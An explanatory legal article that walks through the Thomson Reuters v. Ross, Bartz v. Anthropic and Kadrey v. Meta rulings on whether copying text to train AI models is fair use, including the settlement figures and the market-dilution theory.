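Bibas, an appeals judge on the Third Circuit, heard the case as a trial judge in Delaware. In 2023 he largely refused to decide it without a trial. Before the trial, set for August 2024, he studied the material more closely, concluded that he had not gone far enough, and asked both sides for new briefs. He began his February 2025 opinion by writing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong".

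| Issue | Bibas in 2023 | Bibas in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Originality of the headnotes | For the jury | Original |
| Factor 1: purpose and character | For the jury | Favours Thomson Reuters |
| Factor 2: nature of the work | Leaned towards Ross | Favours Ross |
| Factor 3: amount taken | Leaned towards Ross | Favours Ross |
| Factor 4: market effect | For the jury | Favours Thomson Reuters |

In 2023 he had thought that a headnote's originality depended on how far it overlapped with the decision it summarised. By 2025 he thought the originality threshold in *Feist* was so low that the headnotes plainly met it. He compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes a protected work by choosing what to cut from an unprotected block of marble. On this theory, even a headnote that quotes a decision word for word is original, because the editor chose which words to quote.

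Ross attacked this theory on appeal, arguing that a sentence anyone may copy from a decision can't become private property when someone lifts it out. The objection is good, but it has little bearing on the result, because Bibas found infringement only of headnotes whose wording differed from the decision's.

On the first factor, Ross mainly argued that the copying happened at an intermediate step. It had turned the headnotes into numerical data about the relationships among legal words, and no customer ever saw a headnote. In 2023 Bibas thought that *Sega* and *Connectix*, the Ninth Circuit's reverse-engineering cases, might excuse this. In 2025 he concluded that they did not, because they concerned computer code, which is functional in a way that prose usually isn't, and because the copiers in those cases had no other way to reach the code's unprotected ideas. Ross could have written its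 own questions from judicial decisions, or paid LegalEase to do so.

The second reason is stronger. Courts had already excused intermediate copying of works other than code, including student essays and library books, when the copier had a new purpose. In Bibas's view, Ross had no new purpose, because Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find decisions and Ross used them to build a tool that did the same. Under *Warhol*, a commercial use with the same purpose needs some other justification, and he found none.

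Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found this conclusion puzzling and criticized the opinion for barely engaging with the relevant cases. He was more accepting of the market analysis because Ross had set out to build an alternative to Westlaw.

Bibas gave Ross the second factor because headnotes are much less creative than novels. He gave Ross the third because, following *Google Books*, he counted only what Ross had made available to the public, which included no headnotes. Ross also argued that it had taken only a small percentage of Westlaw's headnotes, but Bibas rejected this argument because a small part of a work can be its heart.

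On the fourth factor, he identified a market for legal research platforms, where Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and a potential market for data to train legal AI. He held that harm to the potential market was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever used its headnotes to train its own search tools. Ross carried the burden of proof and had not shown that these markets didn't exist or would not be harmed.

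The judge's findings on the third and fourth factors are in some tension. If the public received no headnotes, Ross's product substituted for the service that Thomson Reuters built around the headnotes, not for the headnotes as pieces of writing. Under *HathiTrust*, harm counts only when the new use substitutes for the original, and Ross could argue that the original here was a set of short texts nobody could read on its site. Thomson Reuters could answer that people use headnotes to find cases rather than reading them for their own sake, and that Ross's tool did that job with help from the headnotes.

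### Building codes and the appeal

Bibas let Ross appeal before trial on whether the headnotes were original and whether the use was fair. He had called both questions "hard under existing precedent", according to *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases.

While the appeal was pending, the Third Circuit decided another fair use case, *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes*, on 7 April 2026. ASTM writes technical standards, which governments often make binding by referring to them in building codes. UpCodes ran a searchable website where people could read the codes and those standards for free. It posted only versions that governments had adopted, usually not the latest editions, and arranged them by jurisdiction, according to Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair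 use kicks in*. ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have made UpCodes take the standards down while the case continued. The trial judge refused because UpCodes was likely to win on fair use, and the Third Circuit agreed.

UpCodes had copied the standards word for word. The court still found the use transformative because its purpose was to tell people "only what the law is", which differed from ASTM's purpose in writing the standards. ASTM had also failed to prove that UpCodes was taking over its market.

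On 27 April the Third Circuit ordered Ross and Thomson Reuters to file short briefs on what *UpCodes* meant for their appeal. Ross relied on it heavily, and it did help Ross in one respect, because a company had copied entire works for a site that helps people find the law and the copying was probably fair use. But Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* said the decision might also hurt Ross, because Thomson Reuters had better evidence of market harm than ASTM. The comparison also fails because headnotes, unlike adopted building standards, have no legal force. Ross was already free to use the court decisions that do state the law.

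*US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent much of the 11 June oral argument on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. According to Sterne Kessler, Ross's lawyer conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, and had trouble explaining why that didn't defeat the fair use defence.

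### "An ordinary copyright case"

Montgomery-Reeves wrote for a panel that included Judges Restrepo and Bove. Ross had presented the appeal as one about the future of legal AI, but she called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and wrote that courts regularly apply established copyright principles to new technology.

The panel found the headnotes original because the undisputed evidence showed that they had a "creative spark", the minimum that *Feist* requires. It did not rule on the Key Number System, because Ross had not challenged its originality in the briefs. Ross had also stopped disputing that the contractors copied headnotes and that it was responsible for what they did.

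On fair use, Montgomery-Reeves summarised the panel's grounds by writing that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" by using the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". Similar purpose belongs to the first factor, and competition bears on both the first and the fourth. Bibas had found that these two factors favoured Thomson Reuters. He had found that the other two favoured Ross, but they were not enough for Ross to win in either court.

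The evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw was unusually direct. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and charged prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms did switch. Most AI developers will not have left such direct evidence of competing with any one copyright owner.

Calling the case ordinary meant that Ross gained nothing from having put a machine-learning program between the copied text and the customer. Brinsa (2026) reads the ruling this way in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* and argues that the judges cared about what the model was for. The panel's approach fits the Copyright Office's earlier warning against judging any stage of AI development in isolation. The panel judged the finished search engine, a rival to Westlaw, rather than the training run alone, which would have looked like a program analysing text.

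Some reports credit the panel with a broader rule than its stated holding, which does not mention licensing. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, wrote that the Third Circuit had ruled AI training unfair wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. That rule resembles Bibas's finding about a potential market for training data, but an appeals court can affirm a judgment without adopting all of the trial judge's reasons. Thomson Reuters had also argued on appeal that a licensing market was emerging, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, published before the ruling. The broader rule would affect far more developers, because almost any of them could face an emerging licensing market, while few compete directly with the people whose work they copy.

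### Could anyone have written the headnotes differently?

The sharpest criticism of the ruling concerns the merger doctrine. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, and when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, it doesn't protect the expression either, because the first person to write it would in effect own the idea.

The Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to reach a wide public, had filed a brief supporting Ross. In its *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), it described the headnotes as verbatim copying of judges' words plus some basic paraphrase, and found it nearly impossible to see creativity in any individual one. Bibas had rejected the merger argument in one sentence, saying that there are many ways to express a point of law. The Alliance thought this misunderstood the doctrine. Its response to the appeal, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026),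 is subtitled "The Court Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use".

The Alliance has a point about Bibas's reasoning. Almost any statement can be reworded, so if the existence of alternatives alone defeated merger, the doctrine would hardly ever apply. Accurate statements of law leave less room for rewording than most prose, because a small change of wording can change the rule. Westlaw instructs its editors to put accuracy first. A group of Westlaw's smaller competitors, Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), also argued that merger bars protection. They have a practical interest in the answer, because anyone who summarises the same decisions will sometimes produce similar sentences.

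But merger is a weaker defence for the headnotes that Ross lost on. Bibas chose them because their wording differed from the decisions, so each point had already been published in at least two wordings. The lawyers who wrote the memos could have used the judge's, which was free. Merger would be a better argument for headnotes that quote a decision or barely change it, and Bibas did not grant Thomson Reuters judgment on those.

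The Copyright Alliance, which had filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, thought established rules on what copyright protects should decide the case, and the panel largely agreed.

### What it means for generative models

A week after the Third Circuit published its opinion, the Copyright Alliance's Kevin Madigan (2026) drew lessons from it for generative AI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Thomson Reuters had been more cautious. In its appeal brief, it told the judges, "This is not a generative AI case", as Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* reported, and warned them against trying to settle every question about AI training. The Alliance had also acknowledged before the ruling, in *Amicus Briefs in ‘Thomson Reuters v. Ross’ Case*, that the technology differed from large language models.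 Bibas had written that only non-generative AI was before him, and Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's program created no new expression.

Madigan's warning is right about developers' common argument that training is lawful so long as the model doesn't reproduce the works it trained on. Ross lost even though its program never reproduced a headnote. In the Third Circuit, avoiding such reproduction is therefore not a complete defence for a company whose product competes with the source of its training data. The ruling is also a problem for the theory of non-expressive use. The theory can accommodate it if Ross's competition with Westlaw counts as significant market harm, but then the theory protects much less copying than its supporters would like.

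The argument extends most easily to specialised products. A company that trained a model on a medical publisher's reference works and sold doctors a replacement would closely resemble Ross, whether its model quoted the works or wrote new answers. New answers might even weaken the company's fair use defence, because doctors could read them instead of the publisher's text, whereas Ross's customers still had to read the judges' decisions.

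The comparison is much weaker for a general-purpose model trained on novels. The novelist wrote to entertain readers, while the developer's customers may want computer code or a letter to their landlord, so the developer can argue that its purpose is different, which Ross could not. Its copying may also be harder to avoid. Ross needed about 25,000 questions and could have commissioned original ones, but nobody could commission the billions of documents used to train a large language model. A developer could still use licensed or public-domain text, so needing that much text doesn't settle whether it had to copy any particular novel.

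New text written by a model could be evidence that the copying had a different purpose, or it could compete with the authors' own work. Neither Bibas nor the panel had to decide which, because Ross's program wrote nothing. For the same reason, the ruling gives little help to authors who rely on market dilution. Ross competed with one identified company for the same subscribers, which is a much more conventional harm than a flood of new books.

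The ruling does not bind the trial judges in California and New York who are hearing the largest AI suits.

### Rehearing and Supreme Court review

Ross shut down its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, but kept litigating. Shortly after the ruling, it said it intended to seek Supreme Court review, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). On 7 October it asked the Third Circuit to extend its deadline to 3 November for requesting a rehearing en banc, meaning before the full court instead of a three-judge panel. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters did not oppose the extension.

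Ross filed the petition, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The latest reports, from November 2026, show no decision on it. If the full court takes the case, it would normally set aside the panel's opinion, which would again leave the country without an appellate ruling on AI training. If it refuses, Ross will have 90 days to petition the Supreme Court. If that also fails, the case goes back to Delaware, where a jury would still have to consider expired copyrights and the thousands of headnotes that Bibas left undecided.

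## Bartz v. Anthropic: bought books and pirated books

Ross copied text to build a rival to the service it copied from, whereas Anthropic copied novels and journalism to build Claude, a chatbot that writes new text. The suit against Anthropic therefore raised the question of whether copying text to train generative AI is fair use, which the judges in *Ross* did not have to decide. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that training on their books was fair use. By the end of August, Anthropic had agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

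Anthropic paid that much despite winning on training because Alsup judged each of its uses of the books separately, as *Warhol* requires. He held that training models and scanning printed books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.

### How Anthropic got its books

Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". In early 2021 a co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded the pirated Books3 collection. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the shadow library Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), a copy of the pirate library Z-Library, which the FBI later shut down. According to Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), a co-founder messaged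 colleagues "just in time!" when PiLiMi became available, and one replied "zlibrary my beloved".

The total was more than seven million copies but far fewer titles, because there were often several copies of the same book. Anthropic had five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example.

Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed and scanned the pages, and threw the paper away.

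Anthropic put its scans of bought books and its pirated files into the same "research library". Engineers chose sets of books from it for each model and tested which mixes worked best. Anthropic planned to keep every file "forever", including books it had decided never to train on.

### Training and the human reader

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" because Anthropic used the books to teach its models to answer new prompts with new writing. The authors argued that this was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. He accepted the comparison but rejected their conclusion. He wrote that people may have to pay to get hold of a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to make them pay each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

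The authors also argued that Anthropic wanted the creative expression in their books as well as the facts and grammar. Alsup agreed, since the company valued such books for the quality of their writing. He thought this made no legal difference, because a person who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe either.

Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word. But Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the user, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing passage. Alsup compared the filters to the limits Google Books placed on snippets. If Claude's output did infringe, he wrote, the authors could bring a different case. The ruling therefore gives a developer little protection against a plaintiff who can show that its model regurgitates their work.

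Bruni criticises the comparison with human readers because it ignores that training, unlike reading, requires copying. Alsup considered this copying under the third factor, the amount taken. He granted that Anthropic had copied entire books and could have trained on other books or on none, for instance by paying staff writers for examples of good prose. But the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, and a model needs billions of words. Since it was reasonable to use so many books, using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next". This argument is awkward because each author's objection gets weaker as the company copies more authors.

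The authors argued that an explosion of competing books would harm their market. Alsup assumed those books would appear, but compared the complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create competition, which copyright law does not protect authors against. He also assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it.

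The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* accused Judge William Alsup of glossing over the fourth fair use factor, market harm, and misreading *Warhol*. Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which is a poor comparison because a program can write books far faster than any class of pupils. Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, took the prospect of a flood of competing books much more seriously.

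### Buying and scanning

Anthropic argued that scanning was a step in training. Alsup disagreed but found the scans to be fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had bought the printed books and was entitled to keep them. It replaced each one with a digital copy that took up less space and was easier to search, so the number of copies did not rise, and it did not share the scans outside the company. Alsup relied on Judge Leval's remark, in the 1992 trial ruling in *Texaco*, that copying purchased journals onto microfilm to save space might be transformative. Alsup contrasted Anthropic with Napster, the music-sharing service, whose users had multiplied copies by the million.

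Alsup assumed that the authors could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies, but said that copyright does not include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. In practice the authors may receive nothing, because they earn no money when someone resells a used copy. Under this ruling, a developer can lawfully build a library of millions of books and pay most of the money to second-hand dealers.

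Other courts may not follow Alsup. In *Hachette*, the Second Circuit held that the right to turn a printed book into an e-book belongs to the copyright owner. Alsup did not discuss that decision, but a New York judge would have to. Anthropic's position is stronger than the Internet Archive's was, because the Archive lent its scans to the public, but a judge could still treat Anthropic's scans as an unlicensed e-book edition made for a commercial customer.

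The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* disputes that training on scanned books is fair use. Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance, in an article summarised by Copyhype (2026), denies that the law has a "loophole" for people who scan a book and destroy the original. He considers Alsup's decision an outlier that overlooked binding precedent from its own circuit. Edward Lee, a law professor quoted by Bruni, instead complains that the approach favours rich AI companies over start-ups and university researchers, who can't spend millions on books.

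Destroying books to scan them became controversial in 2026. In January the *Washington Post* used court filings to describe Anthropic's scanning. Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026) reported that in August more than a dozen civil society groups, including the Demand Progress Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The groups called it a "hoard-and-destroy practice" that deprives rivals of material they need to compete, and warned that some rare books could disappear for good. They did not ask the commission to restrict training. ITIF, a technology think tank, defended the practice in *AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (2026), drawing on an article by Jack Nicastro in *Reason*. It argued that destructive scanning is an efficient way to turn paper into text and helps companies comply with copyright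 law.

The point about compliance is correct under Alsup's ruling. He treated the scan as a replacement because the paper copy was gone. If Anthropic had kept the paper, it would have had two copies after paying for one, and his reasoning would not have covered the second. A regulator who required AI companies to preserve the books they scan would therefore remove the legal basis for scanning them. The groups' worry about rare books seems stronger to me than their worry about competition, since pulping one used copy of a popular novel leaves rivals plenty of others to buy.

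### The pirated library

Alsup concluded that building a general-purpose library from pirated books was a separate use from training, and not transformative. Anthropic had argued that it copied books only for training, but he noted that it had never trained on some of the pirated books, had kept all of them, and had made the files available to hundreds of engineers. Each pirated copy also replaced one that Anthropic could have bought, so the library displaced demand "copy for copy".

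Anthropic cited *Sega* to argue that a highly transformative end use should excuse the steps leading up to it. Alsup replied that Accolade had bought the game cartridges it copied and copied them solely to learn what a compatible game needed. Anthropic also said that it could have borrowed books from a library or bought used ones without paying the authors anything. Alsup answered that Anthropic had done neither when it downloaded the files. He wrote that its later purchases of some of the same titles would not remove its liability for the infringement, though they might reduce the damages.

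Anthropic's own lawyer weakened the company's position at the hearing by agreeing that claiming a research purpose doesn't entitle people to take any textbook they like, because allowing this would destroy academic publishing.

| | Training copies | Scans of bought books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
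| Amount taken | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Market effect | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not excused; trial to follow |

Alsup denied Anthropic's request for summary judgment on the pirated library. The authors had not asked for summary judgment themselves, so he ordered a trial. He left open whether Anthropic could excuse copies its engineers made from the library for purposes other than training, because the company had disclosed too little about them.

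### Does the source of a copy matter?

Alsup wrote that pirating a book one could have bought is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately uses it for a transformative purpose and then deletes it. But he added that he did not need to rely on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its copies. His holding therefore doesn't cover a developer that downloads pirated books, trains on all of them and then erases them, though he doubted that such copying could be fair use.

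Meta had also taken books from shadow libraries, but Chhabria did not think the unlawful source decided whether its training was fair. Sag rejects Alsup's treatment of pirated copying as a separate use. In his brief to the court hearing the OpenAI cases, he calls the use of "unsavory sources" a matter for the fourth factor, "not a distinct use". On this view, whether access was lawful may matter in some cases, when assessing harm to the author's market.

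A great deal of money depends on this choice. If downloading is a separate use, a developer can win on training and still owe damages for every title it pirated. If the source is only part of the market factor, a judge weighs it against everything that favours the developer, and the harm may look small because a book's author has lost one sale, or none if the company would have bought a used copy.

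The statute gives Sag some support, since none of the four factors concerns how the copier got the work. Alsup did not rest his decision on Anthropic's bad faith, because recent Supreme Court decisions direct judges to look at what a copier did, not what it intended. In *Perfect 10*, the Ninth Circuit also accepted thumbnails that Google had made from images pirated by other websites. Alsup distinguished that case, reasoning that a search engine indexing the whole web picks up pirated images incidentally, whereas for Anthropic "piracy was the point".

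Judge Alsup's reasoning for treating the downloads separately from training is persuasive on Anthropic's facts, because training can't be the reason for keeping a book that the company had decided not to train on. His approach is harder to apply to a developer that trained on everything it downloaded, because the download and the training then look like parts of one project.

In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office counted pirated sources against developers in the fair use analysis. But in its later brief in the OpenAI litigation, the administration asks the judge to consider training by itself and to treat how a company acquired its data as a separate issue, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That helps OpenAI on training, but it would leave room for a result like Alsup's, with separate liability for the downloads.

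### From six books to $72 billion

The fair use ruling left only the pirated copies for trial. Alsup found that Anthropic had pirated six of the three authors' books. Damages for those six would have been at most $900,000, even if the infringement was wilful.

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose books Anthropic had taken from LibGen or PiLiMi. McKool Smith reported that he rejected the company's objection that statutory damages could reach $150,000 per work. The class covered only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office within five years of publication. Registration also had to come before the download or within three months of publication. These rules let every member claim statutory damages, but they excluded many authors whose publishers had never registered their books.

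The final list had 482,460 works, according to the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Multiplied out, the possible awards were:

| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | about $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | about $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | about $72.4 billion |

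Damages were unlikely to stay near the statutory minimum. Mann knew that the books were pirated, and Alsup had already noted that bad faith would matter to whether the infringement was wilful. An award of $15,000 a work, a tenth of the maximum, would have come to $7.2 billion. Even a one-in-fifty chance of the maximum has an expected cost of more than $1.4 billion, nearly the settlement amount. According to the fair use order, Claude was bringing in over a billion dollars a year.

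Winning on training didn't reduce any of these numbers, because the infringement at issue was the downloading.

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review both the class certification and the fair use ruling, and asked Alsup to pause the case in the meantime. Alsup refused in August, writing that an early appeal would let Anthropic seek a "sweeping rule" allowing AI companies to pirate books without ever accounting for how they used them, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*. Anthropic therefore faced the prospect of a jury trial before any appeals court had reviewed the case.

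The authors had reasons to settle too. The Ninth Circuit might have broken up the class, a jury might have accepted a fair use defence, and an appeals court might have cut a multibillion-dollar verdict because its size violated due process. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case by 2026, cited these risks when she overruled objectors who thought $1.5 billion was too little. The settlement was just over four times the minimum statutory damages and about 2% of the maximum.

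### What the settlement covers

Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By then owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%, an unusually high rate for a class action. She awarded the lawyers about $101.6 million in fees, down from the $187.5 million they had requested.

After fees and costs, roughly $1.38 billion remains for the owners, or $3,127 for each claimed work, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). This is slightly more than the $3,109 in the table because the share for the 41,970 unclaimed works goes to the owners who did claim. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the publisher usually gets half. The publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million.

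In return, the owners give up their claims over Anthropic's past use of the listed books as inputs, which includes both the piracy and the copying for training. They keep three kinds of claim:

- claims about anything Claude writes, past or future
- claims about Anthropic's conduct on or after 25 August 2025
- claims about any book that is not on the list

The settlement does not license Anthropic to train on these books in future, although negotiators may well treat $3,000 as a reference price for licences. The narrow release also avoided one of the problems with the rejected Google Books settlement, which would have covered future uses.

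Anthropic must destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi and every copy made from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them. It doesn't have to destroy any models. Some objectors asked for that, but Martínez-Olguín said it went beyond what the settlement could provide. Anthropic stated that none of its commercially released models had trained on any part of the two collections. Alsup had found that the company used parts of both to train models, so both can be true only if it never released those models commercially.

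The settlement ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could rule, so Alsup's views on training, scanning and piracy remain the opinion of one trial judge. Payment may take some time. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027. By early September 2026, two groups of lawyers had appealed over fees, and one class member had appealed over the terms, including the exclusion of unregistered books.

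Owners of 1,802 listed works opted out in time. The judge also accepted late requests from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke, and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells. Both are among 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement and are now suing separately. If a jury found wilful infringement and awarded the maximum on all 1,802 works, Anthropic would owe another $270 million.

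## Kadrey v. Meta: whether AI-written competitors count as market harm

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, held in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) that Meta's training of its Llama language models on copyrighted books was fair use, but he rejected much of Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for downloading their books from shadow libraries and training Llama on them. Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission will be illegal "in many circumstances", and that Meta won because these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments".

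The argument he thought could have won is market dilution, the harm from a flood of competing books that copy nobody's sentences.

### Why the training was transformative

In October 2022, Meta downloaded LibGen, a collection of pirated books, to find out whether books were useful for training. It then tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally didn't hold the rights to license books for AI training, and only one quoted a price. In spring 2023, after staff took the matter to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated files. In all, it downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

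Chhabria found the training "highly transformative" because people read the authors' books for entertainment or education but use Llama to edit emails, translate documents or write code. Several of the authors had testified that they used language models for tasks such as finding recipes and getting tax advice.

Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison between a model and a human reader. A group of law professors supporting the plaintiffs had made it against Meta, arguing that a model trains on a book for the same purpose as a person reads one. Chhabria replied that people don't read by guessing missing words billions of times. He added that a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, while anyone can use Llama to write something new. That difference favored Meta on the question of purpose, but it was also why he worried about the market.

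He also rejected a central argument of the non-expressive use theory, that training takes only unprotected information from books. He wrote that Google's book search would work equally well on books full of gibberish, but a language model needs good prose. It learns from word choice and word order, which are how authors express themselves. The second factor, the nature of the work, therefore favoured the authors, and he returned to the point when discussing market harm.

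### Regurgitation and licence fees

Chhabria wrote that plaintiffs challenging such a transformative use will generally have to win decisively on market harm. He considered three kinds of harm and called the two that the authors had argued "clear losers".

The first was regurgitation. If Llama printed long passages of the plaintiffs' books, people could read those instead of buying the books. Meta had trained its models further to prevent this. Using prompts designed to extract training text, Meta's expert never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got that much in 60% of her tests on the version most prone to regurgitation, but she agreed that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of a book. Chhabria noted that the snippets in *Google Books* had let users see far more of a book without defeating fair use. Other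 researchers have extracted much longer passages of some famous books from a Llama model, so a different plaintiff might do better on this point.

The plaintiffs devoted most of their market argument to lost licence fees. The Association of American Publishers (2025) supported them with a brief that listed deals between publishers and AI developers. Chhabria held that the existence of a licensing market made no difference, because every plaintiff in a fair use case has lost the fee for the disputed use, and counting that loss would decide every case for the copyright owner.

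### How dilution works

The third kind of harm was dilution, and the reasoning behind it runs as follows:

1. A developer copies books without permission, which is infringement unless fair use excuses it.
2. Training on those books makes the model better at writing, especially at writing long texts.
3. People use the model to produce competing books in a tiny fraction of the time an author needs.
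4. Some readers buy these books instead of the ones the model trained on, or never find the human-written books among so many others.
5. Authors earn less and have less reason to write. Copyright exists to protect that incentive, so the loss counts against excusing the copying in step 1.

Selling an original AI-written romance novel does not infringe copyright, so the legal wrong is still the copying of books to train the model. Market harm counts only to the extent that this copying caused it. Chhabria said the right comparison is with a world in which language models exist but have not been trained on copyrighted books. A model trained only on old, public-domain books might still write competing novels, though he expected it to write them less well.

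He expected the effect to vary widely between books. Agatha Christie's sales would probably survive, but AI-written mysteries could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed. Readers would still want the best-known biography of Lyndon Johnson, while lesser-known ones might lose sales. He thought gardening guides and news articles were especially exposed, because their readers mostly want clear, accurate information and may care less who wrote it.

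The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the theory seven weeks earlier, in its pre-publication report of 9 May 2025. The Office acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", but reasoned that the fourth factor covers any "effect" on the potential market. It gave the example of thousands of AI-written romance novels reducing sales of the human-written ones used in training. It also counted imitation of an author's style as market harm, although copyright does not protect style.

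The Office also described a kind of dilution specific to streaming, where services pay musicians from shared royalty pools and AI-generated songs can reduce everyone else's share. It cited a musician whom federal prosecutors charged in 2024 with collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. The case shows how a royalty pool can be diluted, but it is poor evidence that listeners prefer AI music, since the alleged streams were fraudulent.

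The report's status is still uncertain. According to its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* page, the U.S. Copyright Office plans to publish a final version and expects no substantive changes. Soon after the draft's release, the Trump administration tried to remove the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend a ruling that let her stay. Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026), written after that decision, described final publication as only a possibility. The firm also noted that courts had not clearly adopted dilution in any binding fair use decision.

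### Why the authors lost anyway

The plaintiffs didn't mention dilution in their complaint or in their motion for summary judgment. Meta's expert, however, testified that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible effect on sales of their books, at least shortly afterwards. The plaintiffs replied mainly that this was irrelevant. They also referred briefly to an expert's report that cited articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon.

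Chhabria wrote that this raised more questions than it answered. He asked whether Llama itself, rather than some other model, could write such books, and whether the books on Amazon competed with Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's book on domestic violence. He also asked how many sales the competition cost, whether the loss was likely to grow, and how much of the threat would remain if developers could not copy the authors' books.

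The plaintiffs asked Judge Chhabria to infer market harm without data, as the Second Circuit had done in *Hachette*. He declined because *Hachette* involved a much simpler inference, that readers who can download a free copy of a book may not pay for it. To infer harm from Llama, he would have had to assume that people could and would use it to write competing books, that readers would buy those books instead of human-written ones, that the plaintiffs in particular would lose sales, and that training on copyrighted books had made Llama meaningfully better at writing such books.

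Meta carried the burden of proving fair use, and in the Copyright Office's view, owners need not supply their own market data. But once Meta had offered evidence of no harm, Chhabria thought speculation was not enough to rebut it. He wrote that any real evidence of dilution would have sent the fourth factor to a jury, and conceded that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality". The court had not yet certified a class, so the ruling affects only the thirteen authors who sued.

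### Objections to the theory

Meta argued that a model's output counts as harm to an author only if the output itself infringes. A related argument, drawn from *Warhol*, is that training is a separate use from a customer prompting the model and selling the resulting novel. Chhabria answered that "indirect substitution is still substitution", as when a reader buys an AI-written romance in place of a human-written one.

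Chhabria found the training transformative because of the emails, translations and code that people get from Llama. A developer that relies on its model's output to show a new purpose can't easily ask the court to ignore that output when assessing harm. The Third Circuit later took a similar approach in *Ross*.

The second objection is that copyright doesn't protect genre or style, so authors have no right to be free of competition from similar books. Meta cited *Sega*, but Chhabria distinguished the case because Accolade's games did not benefit from the creative expression in Sega's code, whereas training on authors' expression makes a language model write better.

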